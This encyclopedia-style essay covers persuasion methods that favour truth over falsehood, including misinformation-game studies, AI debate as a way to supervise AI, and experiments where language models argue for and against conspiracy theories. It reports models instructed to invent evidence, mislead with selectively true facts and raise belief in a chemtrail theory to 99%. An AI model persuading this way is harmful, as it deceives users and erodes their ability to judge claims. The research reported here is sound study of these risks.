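# Persuasion methods that work better for truth than for falsehood

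## What it means for a method to favour truth

An asymmetric method of persuasion persuades listeners more when the claim is true than when it is false, while a symmetric method works about equally well in both cases. A good speaking voice, a sad story and a large advertising budget are symmetric, whereas a calculation that the listener can repeat seems to favour the accurate claim. Several fields have studied parts of this difference. Economists ask what a buyer should infer from a seller's silence, psychologists test why people believe a headline, and legal scholars argue over how cross-examination affects a lying witness. The difference also matters to AI researchers, because one proposal for supervising AI systems has two of them argue against each other and relies on the honest one having an advantage.

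### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander introduced the vocabulary in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a March 2017 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was answering Tim Harford and Nathan Robinson, who had largely given up on plain argument after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. Harford wanted engaging stories and documentaries instead, and Robinson wanted rhetoric and emotional appeal.

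Alexander objected that the other side can use the same tools. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and owes his life to tobacco-funded research. If the film-makers are equally good, he expects both films to be equally convincing, whatever the facts. Rhetoric worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Violence might favour good causes if they attract more fighters, but he argues that they do so only because people have already come to believe in them some other way. The advantage therefore comes from argument, and violence erodes it by rewarding the ruthless. Someone who relies on symmetric weapons should expect to win about half the time, "by coincidence".

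He exempts logical debate because, in ideal conditions, the side that is right can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. Conditions are ideal, in his sense, when everyone is "charitable and intelligent and wise", and he grants that this may never happen. He also sets minimum conditions for a debate to achieve anything. Two people with opposing views must both choose to talk, respect each other, accept that they may be wrong, and agree on the subject and stick to it, with no audience keeping score. Even then, he expects debate to persuade only the few people willing to argue in good faith, and to do so slowly and partially.

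The claim is too loose to test as it stands. Alexander's phrase "good guys" covers both people who have the facts right and people who are on the right side morally, and only the first group matters here. His remark that logic done right can prove only true things holds for valid deduction from true premises, but very little public argument takes that form. An asymmetry can also favour falsehood, a warning that *Asymmetric Weapons*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits to Davis Kingsley. Harford's article notes that important truths are often dull and that anyone can invent a more engaging falsehood, so a method that rewards novelty would probably favour the liar.

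### The truth advantage

The truth advantage of a method is its effect when people use it for true claims minus its effect when they use it for false ones. The effect here is the average shift in a listener's belief towards the claim, in percentage points. If adding a graph raises belief in true claims by 12 points and belief in false claims by 3, the truth advantage of graphs is 9. If it raises both by 12, the advantage is zero. If it raises belief in true claims by 12 and belief in false claims by 20, the advantage is minus 8, which means graphs favour falsehood.

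A study that tests only true claims produces only the 12. It can show that graphs persuade, but its data fit all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to argue for falsehoods by the same method and with the same effort, and the true and false claims must sound equally plausible at the start. Experiments in which AI persuaders argue for both true and false claims have this design. Much advice on communicating science or public health rests on tests of accurate messages alone, which don't show whether the advice would work just as well for a quack.

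### How far an argument should move a listener

The truth advantage describes what listeners do. What they ought to do depends on how easily a speaker could have come up with the same argument for a falsehood. The likelihood ratio of an argument captures this:

likelihood ratio = P(argument can be produced, if the claim is true) ÷ P(argument can be produced, if the claim is false)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the listener should multiply the prior odds by this ratio. Suppose speakers can find an argument of a certain quality for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A listener who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) ends at 80% (4 to 1), and one who starts at 10% ends at about 31%. Silence is also evidence if the listener knows that the speaker searched for such an argument and found none. The ratio is then 0.2 ÷ 0.8 =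 0.25, and belief falls from 50% to 20%.

A more skilled speaker might be able to find an argument of that quality for 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The ratio is then 1, so the argument should not persuade anyone, even if it is word for word the same one that deserved to persuade people when it came from the less skilled speaker.

Listeners are misled if they fail to notice the change. With the ordinary speaker, a listener who starts at 50% and updates correctly ends up at an average of 68% on true claims (at 80% in 80% of cases and at 20% in the rest) and 32% on false ones, a truth advantage of 36 points. If the same listener keeps applying a ratio of 4 to the skilled speaker, average belief rises from 50% to 68% for true and false claims alike, so the truth advantage falls to zero. An argument's polish is therefore a poor guide to its weight, and a method can stop favouring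 truth with no visible change in the arguments, because speakers got better at making them.

### Discernment and general doubt

Listeners can defend themselves by becoming more sceptical in general, or readier to doubt everything. Experimenters can easily mistake this for discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, because both reduce belief in falsehoods.

Signal detection theory separates discernment from response bias. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler et al., 2022) applies it to news. In this theory, each headline gives a reader some impression of truth, which is stronger on average for true headlines than for false ones. The reader answers "true" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, measures discernment as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response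 bias, written c, measures where the cut-off sits. Both can be calculated from H, the share of true headlines that the reader accepts, and F, the share of false headlines that the reader accepts. If z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A positive c means a lean towards answering "false".

The figures below are invented. They describe a reader before training and after two different courses.

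| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Gap (points) | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 50% | 34 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After a course that breeds doubt | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| After a course that teaches discernment | 93% | 31% | 62 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Both courses cut belief in false headlines from 50% to 31%. A researcher who showed readers only false headlines would rate the courses as equally successful, and would miss that the first also lowered belief in true headlines by 15 points.

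Moving the cut-off can change the gap between true and false without changing sensitivity. After the first course, the gap grew by 4 points while sensitivity did not change. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, showed that differences in average ratings have this defect and can lead researchers to report an improvement that never happened. The truth advantage is also a difference between two averages, so a small positive value may reflect where listeners started on the scale. It deserves more trust when a signal-detection measure also shows an advantage.

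### The dispute over misinformation games

A continuing dispute about online games shows why this matters. In Bad News, a browser game played over a million times, players spend about 15 minutes building a fake-news business using six manipulation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a shorter, related game about COVID-19. The designers compare the games to vaccines because a weak dose of manipulation should build resistance to the real thing. In the early studies, players rated headlines before and after the game. They rated the fake ones as less credible afterwards, and the researchers concluded that players had learned to spot misinformation. But one team left the ratings of true headlines out of its main analysis, and another did not report them at all.

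*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the raw data from five such papers. It measured sensitivity by a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting, and bias by an index that runs from −1 (accept everything) to +1 (reject everything). In one experiment, the sensitivity of Bad News players stayed at 0.88 while their bias moved from −0.16 to 0.14. Across the pooled experiments, sensitivity rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 in control groups, who had played Tetris or nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The shift towards answering "false" was 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a statistically significant difference. A modest benefit remains possible, since the games' effect on sensitivity could lie anywhere between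 about −0.2 and +0.4, based on the published figures.

New data soon suggested the same thing. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications with 353 Canadian students, using more true tweets than the original experiment. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51.

The games' developers have replied twice. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), a team that includes two of the developers, added a round in which players rate headlines and learn whether they were right. Players given feedback were better at telling real news from misinformation than players without it, mostly because they got better at recognising real news. This supports part of the criticism, since the critics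 had said that skill was missing. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments on videos as well as games, with 37,025 participants, and found better discrimination with no added bias.

This is the largest body of evidence in the dispute, but all of it comes from the research group's own studies. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the controversy, gave this as his one reason for hesitating. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them does not correct it. A preprint with a similar method, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reaches the opposite result from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation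 made them stricter but no more discerning, whereas paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment.

The choice of headlines alone can produce an apparent gain. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found a clear improvement after they played Bad News, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Sensitivity barely changed, going from 0.73 to 0.72. Their test had only two true headlines per round and no control group, so it casts doubt on the earlier finding but is weaker evidence about whether the game works.

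The American Psychological Association (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggested that the rise in scepticism may be an artefact of study design, because most of these studies show far more false items than true ones, and readers who notice this have good reason to grow suspicious. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the Tetris players in the Canadian replications rated the same lopsided mix and grew only slightly more suspicious. The pattern also appears outside games. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation may make people warier of both true and false information.

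Whether extra doubt does harm depends on how people already judge news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Added doubt makes readers like these reject true news more often, which is already their more common mistake. It is still unclear whether the games also teach some discernment, and tests that use only false headlines cannot show whether they do.

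### Where an advantage could come from

Training listeners is one way to help them recognise true claims. An asymmetric method, by contrast, must itself make arguments harder to produce or sustain when the claim is false. This advantage has three plausible sources.

True claims have more evidence behind them than false ones. If a bridge was closed on Tuesday, there will be a notice, a gap in the traffic counts and annoyed drivers, and a speaker who says it was closed can collect this evidence. Someone who says it was closed when it was open will find less evidence. The advantage shrinks when speakers can choose which facts to show. In an example Alexander takes from Harford, tobacco companies paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking. Each finding could be true while the overall impression was false. Using true statements to mislead in this way is called paltering.

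Forging a document takes work and may lead to a prison sentence, and a reader who looks up an invented source may find that it doesn't exist. Where these difficulties and risks deter people, fewer false claims get an argument at all, which lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They deter people only if somebody checks, and they shrink whenever forgery tools improve.

Opponents can help a method favour truth by exposing errors. The skilled speaker in the earlier example can find an argument for 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Suppose a rival attacks every argument, defeating three-quarters of those for false claims and, by luck or trickery, a tenth of those for true ones. Arguments then survive for 72% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The ratio of these two rates is 3.6, up from 1 without the rival, so a surviving argument should raise a listener's confidence in a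 claim from 50% to 78%. This gain depends on the rival defeating a larger share of the arguments for false claims than of those for true ones, and on the listener being able to tell a real refutation from a showy one.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker supervisor can reliably evaluate the work of a more capable AI system. People want to use AI for tasks whose results they cannot easily check, such as writing a long program or summarizing thousands of documents. A supervisor who approves whatever looks right encourages the system to produce work that looks right even when it is wrong.

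Debate is one method proposed to favour truth. Two AI systems argue against each other, usually for different answers to the same question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, hears the arguments and picks the winner. The judge does not need to be able to solve the problem alone, as long as each debater can point out the other's mistakes in a way the judge can follow. The formal case for debate depends on when this condition holds, and the condition is harder to meet when arguments are too complex to check.

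In consultancy, the comparison condition for debate, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. The judge can usually question the consultant but has to find the weak points in its argument without help. If judges pick the right answer more often after debates than after consultancies, on the same questions and with equally capable systems, then adding an opponent helped them.

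## AI persuaders arguing for true and for false claims

Consultancy is also roughly how people encounter AI persuasion outside the laboratory. A chatbot argues one side to a single reader, who often lacks the time or knowledge to check the argument. If truth had an advantage even without rivals, checks or penalties, it should appear here, where a fluent persuader may say anything and puts the same effort into true and false claims.

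Many early experiments could not have detected an advantage for truth, because the AI argued in only one direction and might have been just as persuasive in the other. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which the researchers posted in September 2026, still show a reduction of about 20%.

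### The same persuader on both sides

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI classifier screened out people whose descriptions showed firm belief or firm rejection, and the researchers kept only those who rated their confidence in the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI that argued either for the theory, which they call "bunking", or against it. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

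The same model argued both sides and listeners started near the middle, as a test of the truth advantage requires. In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions were also the same except for the side to argue. The model was instructed to build the most compelling case it could, to persist if the participant changed the subject, and to invent supporting evidence if that helped.

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to hardly ever refuse a request. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Study 3 added an instruction to use only accurate claims. The theories count as false in the table, so the truth advantage is the fall in belief when the AI argued against them minus the rise when it argued for them.

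| | Fall when AI argued against | Rise when AI argued for | Truth advantage | Accuracy of claims, against / for (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.7 | −1.6 | 79 / 70 |
| Study 2: standard model | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 | 89 / 77 |
| Study 3: accurate claims only | 11.2 | 4.8 | +6.4 | 91 / 90 |

The differences in Studies 1 and 2 are not statistically significant, so truth had no detectable advantage when the persuader could argue without restrictions. The claims made for the theories were also less accurate than those made against them. In Study 1, an AI fact-checker with web access scored about 20% of the claims for the theories below 40 out of 100, compared with 10% of the claims against them. Participants' beliefs still shifted about as much toward the theories as away from them. One participant began at 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals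 from aircraft to control behaviour. The model cited "classified documents" and independent laboratory findings of metals in the air, and the participant ended at 99%.

Random assignment makes the total difference between the two groups reliable, and in Study 1 it was 25.8 points. The split into a 13.7-point rise and a 12.1-point fall is less certain, because no study included people who rated a theory twice without any persuasion in between. If belief would have risen by one point without persuasion, the real effects would be 12.7 and 13.1 points, and the small advantage for falsehood would become a small advantage for truth. Only a downward drift of more than 3 points would remove the advantage for truth in Study 3.

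### Very large changes, corrections and ratings

The averages in Study 1 don't show how the size of the shifts differed between the two groups. When the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 8% when it argued for the theory. Smaller shifts were more common in the pro-conspiracy group. The AI seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to give one up almost entirely.

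Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, though they want more evidence. The scale could explain part of the pattern. Participants started at about 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the data. They took the ratings minutes after the conversation, so the result is weak evidence about how long the changes last.

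People who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. They read that the AI had probably misled them, confirmed that they understood this, and talked to a second AI that had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2, ending below its starting level in both. This shows that the new beliefs could be reversed, at least within the hour. But the conditions were about as favourable to a correction as they could be. Outside an experiment, few people learn that a chatbot was instructed to deceive them, and fewer still get an immediate reply to each falsehood.

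Before the correction, participants had liked the misleading AI better than the debunking one. In Study 1 they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They judged the two about equally biased, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. Study 2 had the same pattern. One sentence in the paper's later version describes the pooled ratings as favouring the debunking AI, but this is probably a slip, because the results of Studies 1 and 2 and the paper's discussion contradict it. Participants may have preferred the misleading AI because they had picked theories they found partly credible, which the debunking AI had to challenge. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings like these would reward it more for promoting conspiracy theories than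 for debunking them.

### Telling the persuader to use accurate claims

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent evidence. They told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim for both accuracy and persuasion. When it argued for the theories, belief rose by 4.8 points, about 60% less than in Study 2 and about two-thirds less than in Study 1. The effect of arguing against the theories did not change significantly.

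Some of that reduction came from the model not doing its job. It tried to promote the theory in about 85% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, whereas it argued against the theory in over 99% of the others. When the researchers read 60 of the failed conversations, they found that the model often began by advocating the theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in the conversations where it failed to advocate. If x is the average rise in the rest, then

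0.854 × x − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8, so x ≈ 8.1

When the model stuck to its task, then, belief still rose by about 8 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2. Of the total drop of about 7 points, a little over 3 came from the model declining or changing sides and a little under 4 from weaker arguments. (An early version of the paper puts the reduction among compliant conversations at 67%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures.)

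This split is still rough, because the model may have refused to argue for the least defensible theories, leaving easier ones in the sample. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated in which debunking conversations the model would also have argued for the conspiracy theory, and compared only those with the conversations in which it did argue for one. Truth kept an advantage of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 6.1). Weaker arguments therefore account for perhaps half of the 6.4-point advantage in the table, but the true figure could be close to zero.

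The researchers also did not assign the accuracy instruction at random. Study 3 was not separately preregistered, and its participants were different from those in Study 2 and about eleven years younger on average. Study 3 did randomise whether the AI argued for or against a claim, so the evidence that truth had an advantage under the instruction is stronger than the evidence on how much the instruction contributed.

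Like a penalty for forgery, the instruction restricts the speaker, taking away material that the false side needs more than the true side. But it protects listeners only when whoever deploys the AI wants them protected, since a propagandist can leave the instruction out.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

An effect of 8 points remains when the model makes mostly accurate statements, and Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A persuader can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that shows they are innocent, or place two true statements side by side so that the listener draws a false connection.

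Many participants, for example, chose the assassination of President Kennedy. An AI could truthfully tell someone that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy had probably killed him. It could omit that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected the analysis of that recording three years later. A fact-checker would rate the statement fully accurate, and the listener could not object to the omission without already knowing about it.

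Paltering occurred in all three studies, and most claims made for the conspiracy theories were accurate in each. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. Persuaders that are allowed to lie therefore do much of their persuading without lying. Economists analyse the same behaviour as selective disclosure, which listeners can defend against by asking what the speaker has left out.

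Requiring AI persuaders to be accurate helps true claims only to the extent that they have more facts to support them than false claims do. A famous event leaves thousands of records, and some will look odd. If a capable model can find ten odd but accurate facts about almost any event, whether or not there was a conspiracy, then a list of ten such facts has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it almost no evidence of a conspiracy.

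### Newer models and public posts

In Study 4, 1,272 people talked to one of four leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4. Costello and colleagues left each developer's safeguards on and again gave the models permission to invent evidence. These models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o.

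A model can fail to promote a conspiracy theory because it refuses, because it argues the other side or because its arguments are weak. The researchers therefore scored separately whether the model attempted to persuade and whether it openly declined, but their registered analysis counted every conversation, including the refusals. In that analysis, a model that often declines to promote conspiracy theories will show a truth advantage even if its arguments, when it makes them, work equally well in both directions. A gap between two developers' models may thus reflect how often each model complies more than how convincing its arguments are. Each of the eight combinations of model and direction also had only about 160 people, so comparisons between individual models are imprecise.

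Study 4 also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Five AI models scored the stance of each post from 0 (against the conspiracy) to 100 (for it). The researchers subtracted 50 from the stance and multiplied the result by the chance of sharing. A post with a stance of 80 and a 60% chance of being shared therefore scores 30 × 0.6 = 18.

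Here truth did have an advantage, because arguing against the theories shifted this score more than arguing for them did. Private belief and public sharing can differ in this way if people who half believe a theory still hesitate to endorse it publicly, perhaps for fear of looking foolish. The posts were hypothetical, and real users might behave differently. But if the gap between belief and sharing holds outside the experiment, the amount of conspiracy talk online will understate how many people an AI has persuaded.

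### Questions with known answers

The conspiracy studies assume that the theories are false, but some may be true. Participants' choices included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains unresolved. If a theory is true, the studies count arguments for it as arguments for a false claim, which pulls the measured truth advantage towards zero.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a quiz. Participants answered ten two-choice questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. A follow-up study used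 DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Correct when alone | Correct after truthful persuasion | Correct after deceptive persuasion | Truth advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | −9.2 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when arguing for true answers and when arguing for false ones. Liu and colleagues note that percentages can exaggerate the advantage of its false answers, because people who are already right 70% of the time can gain only 30 points but can lose 70. Odds handle this problem better. People working alone gave about 2.4 correct answers for each wrong one. Truthful Claude raised this to 4.7 and deceptive Claude lowered it to 1.2, roughly a doubling and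 a halving, so the two effects were nearly symmetric. DeepSeek's false answers had the larger effect even when measured in odds, which it multiplied by 1.7 when truthful and divided by 2.2 when deceptive.

This experiment had the control group that the conspiracy studies lacked, and its results were much the same. It also forbade web searches, so participants could check the persuader's claims only against what they already knew. Claude was more persuasive than humans, and this advantage was associated with words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which a persuader can use as easily for false claims as for true ones.

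The share of people who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each successive question, while the share who followed it to a right answer did not fall significantly. Once people had seen Claude argue for an answer that they were confident was wrong, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose influence this way. This looks like a modest gain in discernment, although the analysis was exploratory and some of the drop may be general doubt. The gain also depends on listeners sometimes noticing that the persuader is wrong, which they can do only on questions where they already know the answer.

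### Explanations for true and false headlines

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) appears to offer evidence that falsehood has the advantage. In the experiment, 1,192 Americans rated headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. The feedback was honest half the time. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

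A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. These comparisons are sound evidence that a made-up reason persuades better than a bare assertion. The paper's title is based on a different comparison, which the researchers had not registered in advance. In that comparison, deceptive explanations moved ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

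The comparison was uneven because deceptive explanations had more room to change readers' ratings. Pfänder and Altay found that people usually rate true news as more accurate than false news before anyone advises them. An honest explanation therefore mostly confirms what readers already think and can hardly change their ratings, while a deceptive one contradicts them and could shift their ratings across most of the scale. A test of which kind is more convincing would have needed headlines that readers found equally plausible at the start.

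Danry and colleagues also discarded many of GPT-3's explanations so that the honest and deceptive sets contained similar numbers of logically valid arguments, meaning that the verdict follows if the stated reason is true. This isolates how readers respond to the arguments they see, but if good arguments are easier to produce for true claims, it removes that advantage. The labels on the trivia items are also in doubt, because a published example treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

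One result does favour truth, in that logically invalid explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines. Readers apparently notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. They are less able to notice when the reason itself is false, and a deceiver can argue validly from invented facts.

### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how AI arguments for false claims can persuade about as well as arguments for true ones. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and heavy use of facts and evidence. The facts and evidence strategy worked best, moving opinions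 by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models' claims became less accurate as they made more of them. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive-looking of a dozen candidate replies. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

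The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

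Political opinions such as support for a tax are neither true nor false, so these experiments cannot measure whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones. In them, people seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a language model can produce plenty of that for any position. A human arguing for a false claim might run out of things to say and reveal that the claim is weak, but an AI that runs out of accurate points can continue with inaccurate ones without the listener noticing.

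### Persuading people when few facts exist

AI debunking also appears to work because it supplies facts. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) compared eight versions of the debunking dialogue with 1,297 people and found that supplying relevant facts and evidence mattered most. This is a problem for breaking news, when a conspiracy theory can spread before anyone has collected the evidence against it.

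*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy talked to an AI that argued against it, read a fixed list of the facts then available, or talked to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study. The fact list lowered it by only about 1 point in each, so supplying facts was not enough without connecting them to the person's particular suspicion.

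In the Trump study, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI spent less of its time on evidence and reasoning than it did in conversations about long-established theories. It more often urged patience, recommended credible sources and asked people what would change their minds. In the Kirk study, where more information was available, its methods were closer to the usual ones.

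These substitutes for evidence may favor the truth less than evidence does. Someone promoting the conspiracy theory can also dwell on how little the authorities have explained and ask pointed questions about who benefited. In the experiments, the AI argued only against the theories, so the results don't show whether a persuader arguing for them would have done just as well in those first days.

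## Evidence the listener can check

An AI persuader that invents a laboratory finding gets away with it when the reader has no quick way to look it up. Economists have used models called disclosure games to work out what should happen when the reader can check. In these games, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, because the listener can verify it. For example, a restaurant owner with a poor hygiene grade can hide the certificate but cannot safely display a better one.

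The speaker may also be vague. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a message as a set of possibilities, and the speaker may send any set that contains the truth. If grades run from 1 to 5, the owner of a kitchen with grade 2 may say "at least 2" or "between 1 and 4", or say nothing, but may not say "at least 3".

### Unravelling

In separate papers of 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that hiding evidence should completely fail to mislead listeners who think about why a speaker is silent. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and every seller can prove the number for free. Sellers want the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and buyers want an accurate one. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would estimate the average, 3. A seller of quality 5 could then raise the estimate by two points by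 disclosing, so buyers would lower their estimate of sellers who stayed silent.

| Qualities still silent | Correct estimate after silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | Quality 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Quality 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | Quality 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Quality 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It cannot stop early, because the best seller in any group of mixed quality is better than the group's average. By the end, buyers take silence to mean the worst quality. They also take a vague message to mean the worst quality it allows, so they read "at least 2" as 2.

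A buyer's belief in a claim such as "the quality is at least 4" ends at 100% if the claim is true and at 0% if it is false. This truth advantage of 100 points is the largest possible, and it requires neither an opponent nor an expert buyer.

Such a strong result needs strong conditions. Disclosure must be cheap. If proving the quality costs more than half a point, a seller of quality 2 does better to stay silent and pass for 1.5. Buyers must also know that the seller has the evidence. Suppose half of all sellers have never had their product tested and cannot prove this. Tested sellers of qualities 1 and 2 can then hide among them, and the correct estimate after silence is

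(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.6

Even buyers who reason perfectly therefore treat a seller of quality 1 as a 2.6. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) adds partial verifiability to these causes of failure. If the only certificate available says "pass" for every quality from 3 to 5, a seller of quality 5 cannot prove that it is better than a seller of quality 3 or 4.

Sellers also have to know what buyers want. A cider maker who can't tell whether a customer prefers sweet or dry has no particular reason to state the sugar content, so the customer can infer little from its absence. A good reputation can also make disclosure unnecessary, so the best sellers may stay silent as well as the worst. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) summarises field studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants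 with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them either, while those rated slightly lower did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

### Listeners trust silence too much

Even where all these conditions hold, listeners still have to draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, turned the five-quality example into a laboratory game for 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired them at random and showed a secret number from 1 to 5 to one member of each pair, the speaker. The speaker could report the true number or stay silent, and the listener then guessed it. Everyone knew that listeners earned more for closer guesses and speakers earned more for higher guesses.

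Speakers reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time. But they reported only 11% of 1s and 44.5% of 2s, although theory predicts that they would report every 2. Speakers gained by hiding a 2, because listeners who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average after silence. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, listeners guessed 3.4 after silence, when the true average was 2.6.

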